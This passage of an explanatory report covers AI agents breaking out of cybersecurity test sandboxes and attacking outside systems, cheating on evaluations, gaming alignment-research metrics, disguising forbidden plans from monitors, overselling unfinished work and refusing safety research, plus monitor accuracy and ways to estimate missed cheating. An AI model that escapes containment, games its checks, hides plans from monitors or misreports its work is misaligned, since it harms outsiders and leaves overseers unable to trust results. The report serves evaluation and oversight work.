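Independent investigations take longer still. METR has said a full one could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. In September it agreed with Anthropic on an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend. In October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). The findings on the hacking incidents don't yet seem to be public. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is about how AI speeds up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own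 development?* describes it as separate from the investigation.

AISI planned to have METR review its incident too. METR staff who spend months on these investigations can't test new models during that time.

### Interrupted and less realistic tests

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It also paused outside cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that both had resumed by the end of August, less than six weeks later. That is a long time when new models arrive every few months, and during the pause outsiders couldn't check what Anthropic's unreleased models could do in a cyberattack. OpenAI says its response caused significant cost and delay to its research, but doesn't say how much.

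The tests that resumed require more work. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to have the model try to break out of the sandbox, under close human supervision, before the evaluation begins. It also asks them to confirm that every task is solvable, state what is in and out of scope, and use a monitor that stops any run in which the model leaves that scope. By default, the model gets no internet access.

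Cutting off internet access is the obvious precaution, but it makes the test less like a real attack. Human attackers can download tools and look things up, which is why AISI had allowed internet access. Testing a model without it may understate how dangerous the model would be when used by a criminal with an ordinary connection. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access and is building finer controls to try to keep some of the realism.

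As a compromise, evaluators can allow only the connections a task needs. OpenAI had tried this, letting its agents install software through an internal service but giving them no direct internet access. According to OpenAI, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. Evaluators can watch a single connection more easily than the whole internet, but they still have to assume that a capable model will look for flaws in it.

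The other precautions can affect the measurement too. If a monitor ends a run when the model leaves its scope, the evaluator has to decide whether to count that run as a failure or discard it. METR had the same problem with Sol. Spelling out the limits can change how the model behaves, as the reminders in *CheatBench* did.

Evaluators can avoid endangering outsiders by simulating the internet, but then they can't be sure that the model would behave the same way on real systems. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring from this result how they would behave in reality.

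### Were these failures of containment?

A sceptic could reasonably say that the evaluators are blaming models for their own poor security. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI gave its agents open internet access without any monitoring designed for the evaluation, and admits it was too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. OpenAI already monitored the chains of thought of many of its agents, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

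Evaluators also set some of the impossible tasks that pushed agents towards cheating. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

But models behaved differently under similar containment. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. These numbers are small, and the runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. Still, poor containment alone can't easily explain a gap that large.

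Anthropic tested the models' role in its incidents more directly. It restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

OpenAI's case is the hardest to blame on carelessness, since the company had tested its sandbox and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

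The sceptic is right about why outsiders were harmed in Anthropic's tests, and largely right about AISI's. But better containment would require more security staff and monitoring, and would make tests less realistic. Evaluators could reduce all of these burdens if models stopped when they couldn't finish a task honestly. OpenAI is now training its models to do that, but evaluators also have to make stopping possible. In Anthropic's January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. SC Media reports that it tried and failed eight times to quit the exercise before it attacked someone else's machine.

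## Why is cheating more damaging in AI safety and security research?

AISI argues that successful cheating is "especially dangerous in domains where verifying success is hard", and gives AI safety and security research as examples. Its concern is that a gamed result in these fields is less likely to be noticed, and that until it is, people may rely on it for decisions that could cause serious harm. AISI also worries about cyber operations and military decision-making, but there the reason is that an unintended action could be very damaging even if everyone noticed it at once.

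Cheating matters more as agents do more of the research. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% from September.

### Which false results come to light?

People have many chances to notice a fault in ordinary software. If a model only pretends to fix a program, the program may crash or return a wrong total, and someone who had nothing to do with the test will complain.

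In February 2025, Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that wrote small programs to do heavy calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana said these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Outsiders timed the published code and found that one program with a huge claimed speed-up was slower than the original. Within days, Sakana acknowledged that the agent had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check for correct results. The flaw had misled the company, but anyone with the right chip could repeat the measurement.

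Speed measurements can also mislead when nobody cheats. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

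Faults in code aren't always obvious, though. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of a set of software tasks. METR also looked for problems such as missing documentation, too few tests and code that was hard to maintain, and concluded that automatic scoring overestimated the model's ability. *Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested* describes a more extreme case, in which agents had to build a software library and some could consult the scoring program while they worked. Those agents scored almost perfectly, but they had put what the program checked for into a throwaway demonstration and left the library itself unused. The first person who tried to use the library would probably have discovered this.

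A claim that a model is safe may never be tested in that way. Suppose evaluators wrongly conclude that a model won't deceive its users. The model may still behave well for months because it hasn't yet been in a situation where it would deceive someone. During that time, users see the same behavior they would see if the evaluators had been right.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) develops this argument in detail for alignment research done by AI agents. It calls a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success, like proving a theorem, and "fuzzy" if it doesn't. It focuses on fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. One example is deciding what we can infer from an honesty test about a powerful model's behaviour after release. Researchers can't check that inference by giving the model a chance to do serious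 harm and watching what it does.

In most fields, researchers eventually correct their mistakes because later experiments fail or products don't work. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Their mistake lasted decades but did little harm. If a developer wrongly concludes that a dangerous model is safe, it may learn of the mistake only when the model causes harm.

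Research is often hard, so the link between difficulty and cheating matters here too. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Few research tasks are impossible, so these figures are probably near the worst case. But *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek V4 Pro games a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight and how capable the grader is. If models game tasks more when they expect weak checks, which seems likely, safety research would have more cheating as well as fewer ways to notice it.

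### A working exploit and a claim of security

Security research produces some results that are very easy to verify and others that are almost impossible to verify. If an agent says it has written an exploit (code that uses a weakness to break into a system), someone can run the code on a fresh copy of the system and see whether it gets in. They don't have to trust the agent or read its transcript. The fresh copy matters because the agent may have reached its goal some other way, as OpenAI's agents did with the ExploitGym flags.

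There is no similar way to check a report that an agent found no vulnerabilities. The report reads the same whether the agent searched carefully, searched badly or didn't search at all. Suppose half of all programs of a certain type contain a serious vulnerability, and a careful search finds it 80% of the time. If a careful search finds nothing, there is still a 17% chance that the program is vulnerable. If the agent reported finding nothing without searching, the chance is 50%, but the reader has no reason to think it is higher than 17%.

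The release of GPT-5.5 shows why a repair is harder to prove than a flaw, although nobody accused the model of cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's safeguards. This proved that the safeguards could fail. OpenAI then said it had addressed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak, but AISI could not properly test that version. Even if OpenAI was right, blocking every known jailbreak doesn't rule out one that nobody has found.

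A successful attack in a test also doesn't prove that a model could break into other systems. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, the networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI couldn't say for sure whether it could break into well-defended systems. The attacks proved that those particular networks were vulnerable, and any broader conclusion was a judgement.

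### Agents that gamed their own alignment research

AI agents have already cheated while doing safety research, though so far mostly in experiments where researchers were looking for it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small, weak model teaches a larger one and the aim is to get the larger model to perform as well as it can despite its poor teacher. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

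Each agent had a workspace, a forum shared with the other agents, and access to a server that scored its ideas by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (trained strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak teacher's score)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached its full potential. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

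Some of the agents also tried to game the PGR. On maths problems, one agent skipped the teacher entirely and had the strong model choose the most common answer, because that answer was usually correct. On a task where the strong model had to predict whether code was right, an agent found it could run the code against tests and read off the result. These tricks can raise the PGR, but they don't show how a weak supervisor can guide a stronger model. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries but doesn't explain how it found them.

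The legitimate result of 0.97 also did not fully generalise. The agents developed their best method on chat tasks, and when Anthropic tried it on unseen tasks, it scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on maths and made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that this last trial was an early test of a single idea with a simple scoring method.

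*PostTrainBench* (2026) tested whether agents could improve other language models by training them further. All the agents showed that they knew not to train on the test data, and they mostly looked for other data. Yet GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly gamed a benchmark called BFCL, for three of the four models it had to improve. It often failed to recognise what counted as cheating, so some of this may have been a misunderstanding, but the result is invalid either way.

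In the most informative study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, publicly available models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. For each idea, an agent wrote a short paper describing the method before it saw any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent the trained model to a separate program for evaluation.

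Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. Under this average, a method that leaves any one benchmark unimproved scores zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by gaming just one. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

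According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues looked for cheating at two stages. Before training, one LLM monitor read the code to check for forbidden data, and another checked that the code matched the agent's paper. After the runs, a monitor scanned every transcript, including the chain of thought, and Claude Opus 4.8 reread the suspicious ones in full. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating.

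In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it created training data that imitated a benchmark and tried to get it past the monitor. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None was the method that Chen and colleagues reported for any behaviour.

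Resubmitting the same method and keeping the best score can make the method look better than it is. Suppose a method really closes 20% of the gap, and its score varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If an agent submits it ten times, the best score will average about 23%. Honest searches have the same problem, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best result is biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150. In the same example, the highest score among 150 equally good methods would average about 25%.

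Cheating was therefore rare in this study and did little damage. This is only partly reassuring, because the 2.4% excludes any cheating the monitors missed, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The agents were also working on behaviours that already had good benchmarks.

### How a gamed result spreads

Agents that learn from each other's results may also build on results that are mistaken or were obtained by cheating. In the August study, agents shared a forum and a leaderboard and could extend one another's code. The forum may have helped them build on good results, since the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when Chen and colleagues removed it in a test on sycophancy. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

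A gamed result can do more harm when it becomes a tool for further research. Suppose an agent has to build a test for deception and submits one that scores well only because it picks up a quirk in the examples, such as answer length. A second agent uses the test to choose the best training method. A third applies that method to a new model, and the developer cites the model's low deception score in deciding to release it. Only the first agent cheated, so a reviewer who checked the other two would find that they had done everything correctly.

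Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to grow. Today, people mostly decide what to measure, and agents try to improve the score. Once agents design the measures too, any flaw in a measure will affect all later work that relies on it.

The next step is for one generation of models to help make the following one safe. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an automated audit of its behaviour, close to the released model's 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Bowkis and colleagues consider what would happen if developers relied on this approach repeatedly. If developers wrongly judged one model to be safe, that model would then help produce the safety evidence for its successor.

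Developers can protect themselves from a single bad result by relying on many studies, but only if the studies don't all share the same weakness. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe model always passes a certain kind of study, and a dangerous one passes half the time. If the model passes ten independent studies, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rest on the same false assumption, which would let any model pass them. The chance that the model is dangerous is then about 9%, and an eleventh study based on the same assumption would barely lower it.

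AI-generated research could easily have this weakness, because agents built from the same model share the same training and may make the same mistakes. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, reviewed the code and confirmed the cases of cheating. If it wrongly treats a practice as legitimate, it may use that practice as a researcher and approve it as a reviewer. It did identify its own repeated submissions as cheating, so checks by the same model still have some value, but the study can't measure how much cheating it missed.

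A model from another company might catch some of what Opus 4.8 misses, but different models can share blind spots because developers train them on much of the same text and train them to produce work that people approve of. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training for approval tends to remove the mistakes reviewers notice and leave the ones they don't, so human reviewers would be worst at catching the errors that remain.

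### How often do agents mislead the people they work for?

The August study used agents in a specially designed setting, while *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, looked at real use. Transluce examined 8,600 transcripts from a public collection called SWE-chat and from its own staff's work with coding agents. It says it used real transcripts partly to avoid evaluation awareness.

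Transluce built judges to look for agents that oversell their success or evade monitoring. An agent oversells its success if, for example, it says an unfinished task is done, exaggerates how certain it is or hides an ongoing error. It evades monitoring if it weakens a review process without the user's permission.

| Severe cases | Public transcripts | Transluce's own transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
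| Evading monitoring | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The risk to safety research depends heavily on which of these rates applies. If a team gives agents 100 separate tasks, and each has a 1.8% chance of a severely oversold result, there is an 84% chance that at least one will be severely oversold. At 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. The lower rate comes from people at an AI research lab, whose work may be more like safety research. But a judge reading a transcript can only recognise overselling if the transcript contains evidence of it. When an agent overstates what an experiment implies about a future model, the transcript may contain nothing that contradicts the claim.

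Agents can also hand over faulty work without trying to mislead anyone. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that seemingly complete assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

Sabotage would be worse than overselling, because the agent would be trying to make the safety research fail rather than to get its own work accepted. AISI suggests that a model might do this if it had learned to protect its own capabilities or those of its successors. Cheating and sabotage may be connected, since models that learn reward hacking in training can also become more likely to sabotage.

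AISI has tested for sabotage in two ways. In the first test, the model works as a research agent inside an AI company and has opportunities to undermine safety research, but nobody prompts it to do so. In the second, the model takes over work in which the earlier reasoning and actions are the start of a sabotage attempt, and AISI checks whether it continues the attempt. The second test is a good match for how research agents work, because they often pick up unfinished work from other agents. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues applied both tests to four Claude models in April 2026: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

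An earlier round of testing, reported by Souly, Kirk and colleagues in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage by any of four frontier models. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in safety research. Refusals slow the work, but they can't mislead anyone about a result. The absence of confirmed sabotage is good news, but a clean result like this is hard to verify, and AISI itself describes evaluation awareness as a key problem for such tests.

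### The case against singling out AI research

People also make mistakes and commit fraud. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel invented data for dozens of papers before colleagues reported him in 2011. Bowkis and colleagues accept that alignment research done by humans contains undetected errors. They note that scientific fields have rejected well-supported ideas, and that researchers correct their mistakes less reliably in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test.

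Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons, besides the shared blind spots, why research by AI agents could be worse than research by humans. Agents may make strange mistakes that reviewers don't expect, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may feel pressure to hurry. Eventually, agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow. These reasons are plausible, but they are not a measured comparison of undetected errors in human and AI research.

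Scale is probably the strongest reason for concern. Stapel's fraud affected his own papers and those that relied on them, but if a widely used model tends to overstate results, it could do so in hundreds of projects at once.

Research by AI agents also has advantages. An agent's transcript can provide a complete record of every step, which human researchers rarely leave. Repeating the work is cheap, since the agents in the August study cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. A team could spend part of that saving on repeating important experiments, and on expert review or formal proof where repetition isn't enough.

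Another good objection to AISI's claim is that much safety research has measurable results. Chen and colleagues chose their ten behaviours partly because public benchmarks already existed for them. They also gave 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose a method. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on each of the seven behaviours that people had submitted ideas for. The comparison favoured the agents, because only they could improve their methods after seeing results. Still, the agents found methods that worked on new tests, and the cheating didn't affect the reported results.

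AISI's claim therefore applies to some safety research much more than others. Training a model to be less sycophantic on a set of benchmarks is fairly similar to ordinary programming, because a separate test can show whether it worked. Whether those benchmarks predict how the model will treat real users is much harder to check. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction, and say their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

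Agents also don't yet seem reliable at creating benchmarks. On the evaluation-design task in the new suite from Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The article also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but it doesn't explain what the bar was. Both statements can be true if an evaluation could clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use. In that case, the models have improved, but METR still can't leave this work to them.

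Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task that depends on judgement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Chen and colleagues propose leaving this part of the work to people. A human would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and humans would refine what the agents find.

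## Can evaluators catch cheating by reading transcripts or asking the model?

A transcript often shows how the model got its answer, which a grader can't determine from the final answer alone. Evaluators can read the transcript themselves or give it to an LLM monitor, and they can search the chain of thought for signs that the model knew it was breaking a rule. They can also ask the model afterwards whether it cheated. Each method catches some cheating, but measuring how much they miss is much harder.

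### What people can read

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 runs, in which nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity exercises ten times. Many transcripts were longer than 10,000 words, so staff read only a sample of failed runs from ten exercises and used statistics and automatic searches on the rest. This was enough to find a serious fault. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and almost all of the model's messages in them were refusals.

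To find cheating, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, and runs by models that solved hard tasks while failing easier ones. These checks are sensible, but they can miss a model that cheats only after failing honestly for hours, because its long transcript looks much like that of a run that succeeded honestly after a long effort.

Reading a random sample of transcripts can find common problems but works badly for rare ones. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) calculates how many clean transcripts people must read to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more, assuming that reviewers notice 80% of violations. At a 5% rate, each transcript has a 4% chance of revealing a violation. The chance of seeing none in 75 transcripts is then 0.96^75, or about 5%, so 75 clean transcripts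 are roughly enough. By the same reasoning, ruling out a rate of 0.3% takes about 1,250.

Reviewers also misjudge what they read. Mohl and colleagues had five people grade transcripts, and warn that the grades may still miss violations, particularly in long runs with difficult code. The reviewers would have struggled to find some of the flaws without the monitors' help. Other cases were hard to classify even though the facts were clear. One model broke into a program with a secret key it apparently remembered from training, and neither the human grader nor the monitors were sure whether this was a violation.

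Better tools can make human review faster. *Transect* (2026) describes software that turns a long transcript into an account of what the agent did, with links to the original messages so a reviewer can check each point. The reviewer still relies on the software to select what belongs in the account, and for some analyses a language model makes that selection.

### AISI's study of five models

In July 2026 AISI published the results of running an LLM monitor over its own cybersecurity evaluations. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, and AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which takes its figures from AISI's charts, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. The percentages for the other four models are consistent with 475 runs each.

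| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs per model, the 6.3-percentage-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is probably real. The gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. The true margins are wider, because runs at the same exercise are likely to be more alike than runs at different exercises.

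AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. It thinks the details of a model's training matter more. Models tried to cheat by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer, sometimes doing more than one of these in the same run.

AISI's monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and labels both individual actions and the run as a whole. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. AISI doesn't publish that estimate but says the monitor may have missed some cases, so the cheating rates are best treated as lower bounds.

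This is a reasonable way to test a monitor, but it can't show how the monitor would do on a form of cheating that nobody at AISI has noticed yet, because people had already recognised the cheating in the test examples.

The rates are also lower bounds only if false alarms are rare. AISI worked to reduce them, but it doesn't say how many remain or whether people confirmed every flagged run. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs and caught 90% of cheating runs, a flag rate of 7.8% would mean a true cheating rate of about 3%.

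### The arithmetic of an imperfect monitor

Suppose a model cheats in 10% of 1,000 runs. A monitor catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The monitor flags 135 runs, 45 of them wrongly, and misses ten runs in which the model cheated. If the evaluator counted every flagged run as a failure, a third of those failures would penalize honest runs. The share of wrong flags rises when cheating is rarer. If the model cheated in only 1% of runs, the monitor would flag about 59, and roughly 85% of those would be honest.

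People can rule out the false alarms by reading the 135 flagged transcripts instead of all 1,000. Finding the ten missed cheats is much harder, because they are among the 865 runs that look clean. A reviewer who reads 50 of those at random will more likely than not find no cheating.

An evaluator who knows the monitor's error rates can estimate the true amount of cheating without finding every case:

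true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (13.5% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 10%. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form. Subtracting 5% in the numerator removes the flags the monitor would raise even if nobody cheated. Dividing by the difference between the two rates then allows for the cheating the monitor misses.

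*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models used as judges, and estimates their error rates from examples with known answers. The correction gives only a total, so an evaluator can't use it to identify the ten missed runs or to decide which scores to change.

The correction also depends on measuring the error rates accurately, especially for a weak monitor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the detection and false-alarm rates are close together. If the false-alarm rate in the example were really 3%, the corrected estimate would rise from 10% to about 12%. At the same 10% cheating rate, a monitor that catches 50% of cheating and flags 30% of honest runs would flag 32% of all runs. The formula gives 10% with those error rates, but it would give 18% if the false-alarm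 rate were really 28%.

Evaluators can reuse a monitor's measured error rates on a new model only if the monitor makes mistakes at the same rates on that model's transcripts. Suppose two models each cheat in 10% of runs, but the second cheats more subtly, so the monitor catches 60% of its cheating instead of 90%. If the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of honest runs from either model, it would flag 10.5% of the second model's runs. An evaluator using the error rates measured on the first model would then estimate that the second cheats in 6.5% of runs, and wrongly conclude that it is more honest.

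### How good are real monitors?

Mohl and colleagues measured this for several types of benchmark flaw by running two monitors over 1,081 transcripts and having people check 333 of them. The flaw closest to cheating is access to information that lets the model pass without doing the intended task.

| Monitor | Violations caught | False alarms among clean runs | In 1,000 runs with 100 violations |
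|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% | 30 missed, 144 false alarms |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% | 58 missed, 45 false alarms |
| Flag from either | 75% | 20% | 25 missed, 180 false alarms |

Using both monitors barely reduced the number of misses compared with using GPT-5.4 alone. The two often disagreed, but usually not because Sonnet had caught something GPT-5.4 missed.

These results probably understate what a careful evaluator could achieve. Mohl and colleagues wanted monitors that would work across many benchmarks and didn't try to maximize their performance. On one hacking benchmark, their monitors flagged almost every run, probably because finding hidden information is a normal part of hacking. CAISI had similar trouble with capture-the-flag exercises, and its monitors became much more reliable once it gave them the intended solutions. Clearer rules in the task instructions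 also reduced false alarms.

However, the human graders could see the monitors' verdicts when they graded these transcripts. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the verdicts from graders, since people may be inclined to agree with them. If the verdicts swayed these graders, the monitors' real error rates are higher than those in the table.

Monitors do much better when the behaviour is obvious. Dubois and colleagues tested a refusal monitor that sorted 99% of transcripts correctly into four categories. *EvilGenie* (2025) found an LLM judge highly effective at detecting reward hacking in unambiguous programming cases. Evaluators can compare detectors more fairly on tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, because they know where to look. But good results on blatant cheating don't show that a monitor will catch a subtle case in a transcript hundreds of pages long.

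Monitors may be less reliable on long transcripts. Language models tend to overlook details in the middle of long texts, and Dubois and colleagues list the effect of transcript length on monitors as an open question. They suggest splitting long transcripts into pieces. This helps a monitor catch a single forbidden action, but it could hide cheating that only becomes clear from comparing an early step with a much later one.

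### Why ten missed runs can matter

If a monitor misses ten cheats in 1,000 runs and they are spread evenly across the tasks, they raise each pass rate by about one percentage point. But cheating tends to be concentrated on long, hard tasks, where the monitor may also be least able to detect it, so pass rates on those tasks could rise by more.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 runs are on the hardest tasks, and the model passes ten of those honestly, a rate of 20%. If all ten missed cheats are among the other 40, the recorded pass rate is 40%. In the earlier example with 8-hour and 32-hour tasks, the same rise on the longer tasks increased the time horizon from 14 hours to 20. The time horizon estimate would be more than 40% too high, even though the monitor classified 94.5% of all runs correctly.

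An evaluator can guard against this by having people read the transcript of every pass on the hardest tasks, whether or not the monitor flagged it. In this example that means reading 20 long transcripts, which is a much better use of the reviewers' time than reading 20 chosen at random.

### What "no known cheating" means

AISI's assurance that no known cheating has inflated its published results covers only the cheating that its methods can detect.

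If models pass 20 tasks by cheating and reviewers catch 18 of those passes, the evaluator removes the 18 and publishes the rest, which include two false passes. The evaluator can honestly say that it knows of no remaining cheating, but it could say the same if reviewers had caught only ten.

Readers could interpret such a statement better if the evaluator published the number of cheats it removed and an estimate of its detection rate. Dividing the number caught by the detection rate gives the likely total. If an evaluator caught 18 cheats, it likely missed about two at a 90% detection rate, but about 18 at a 50% rate.

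Finding few cheats is reassuring only if the check would have found more had there been more. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge that was used on commercial agents and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. When a judge misses that much, a flag rate near zero is almost no evidence that cheating is rare.

Evaluators can estimate the detection rate by having two people search the same transcripts separately. Ecologists use a similar method to count animals they can't see all at once. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 cheats, the other finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the cheats, that suggests a total of 18 / 0.6, or 30, of which the two together found 26. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers notice the same obvious cases and miss the same subtle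 ones, which is likely with cheating.

### Three other searches

CAISI searched transcripts it had collected for other purposes. Its system gives each transcript to three language models, along with the intended solution, the original score, and a list of known types of cheating with examples. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating.

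Hamin and Edelman report that models passed by cheating in 4.8% of the transcripts from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which models must attack a server through a particular known vulnerability. The models that cheated disabled the server in some other way. On Cybench the rate was 0.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in public software, it was 0.1% for looking up the answer and 0.2% for gaming the grader. All of these rates are lower bounds.

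The averages hide large differences between models and between tasks. CAISI ran five models once each on 498 SWE-bench tasks, and all five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini. That is 0.2% of all runs but 1% of o4-mini's. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks, so the 4.8% depends heavily on a few badly designed tasks.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, found a far higher rate on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark based on bugs that programmers have already fixed. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an AI auditor that read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without being told which runs had passed. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Most of these fixes came from the public web, and some came from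 the software's version history, which the test's designers had left in place.

Cursor doesn't give an error rate for the auditor, but it reran the benchmark with both routes closed, and the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This shows that retrieving answers had inflated the score, though by much less than the 63% might suggest.

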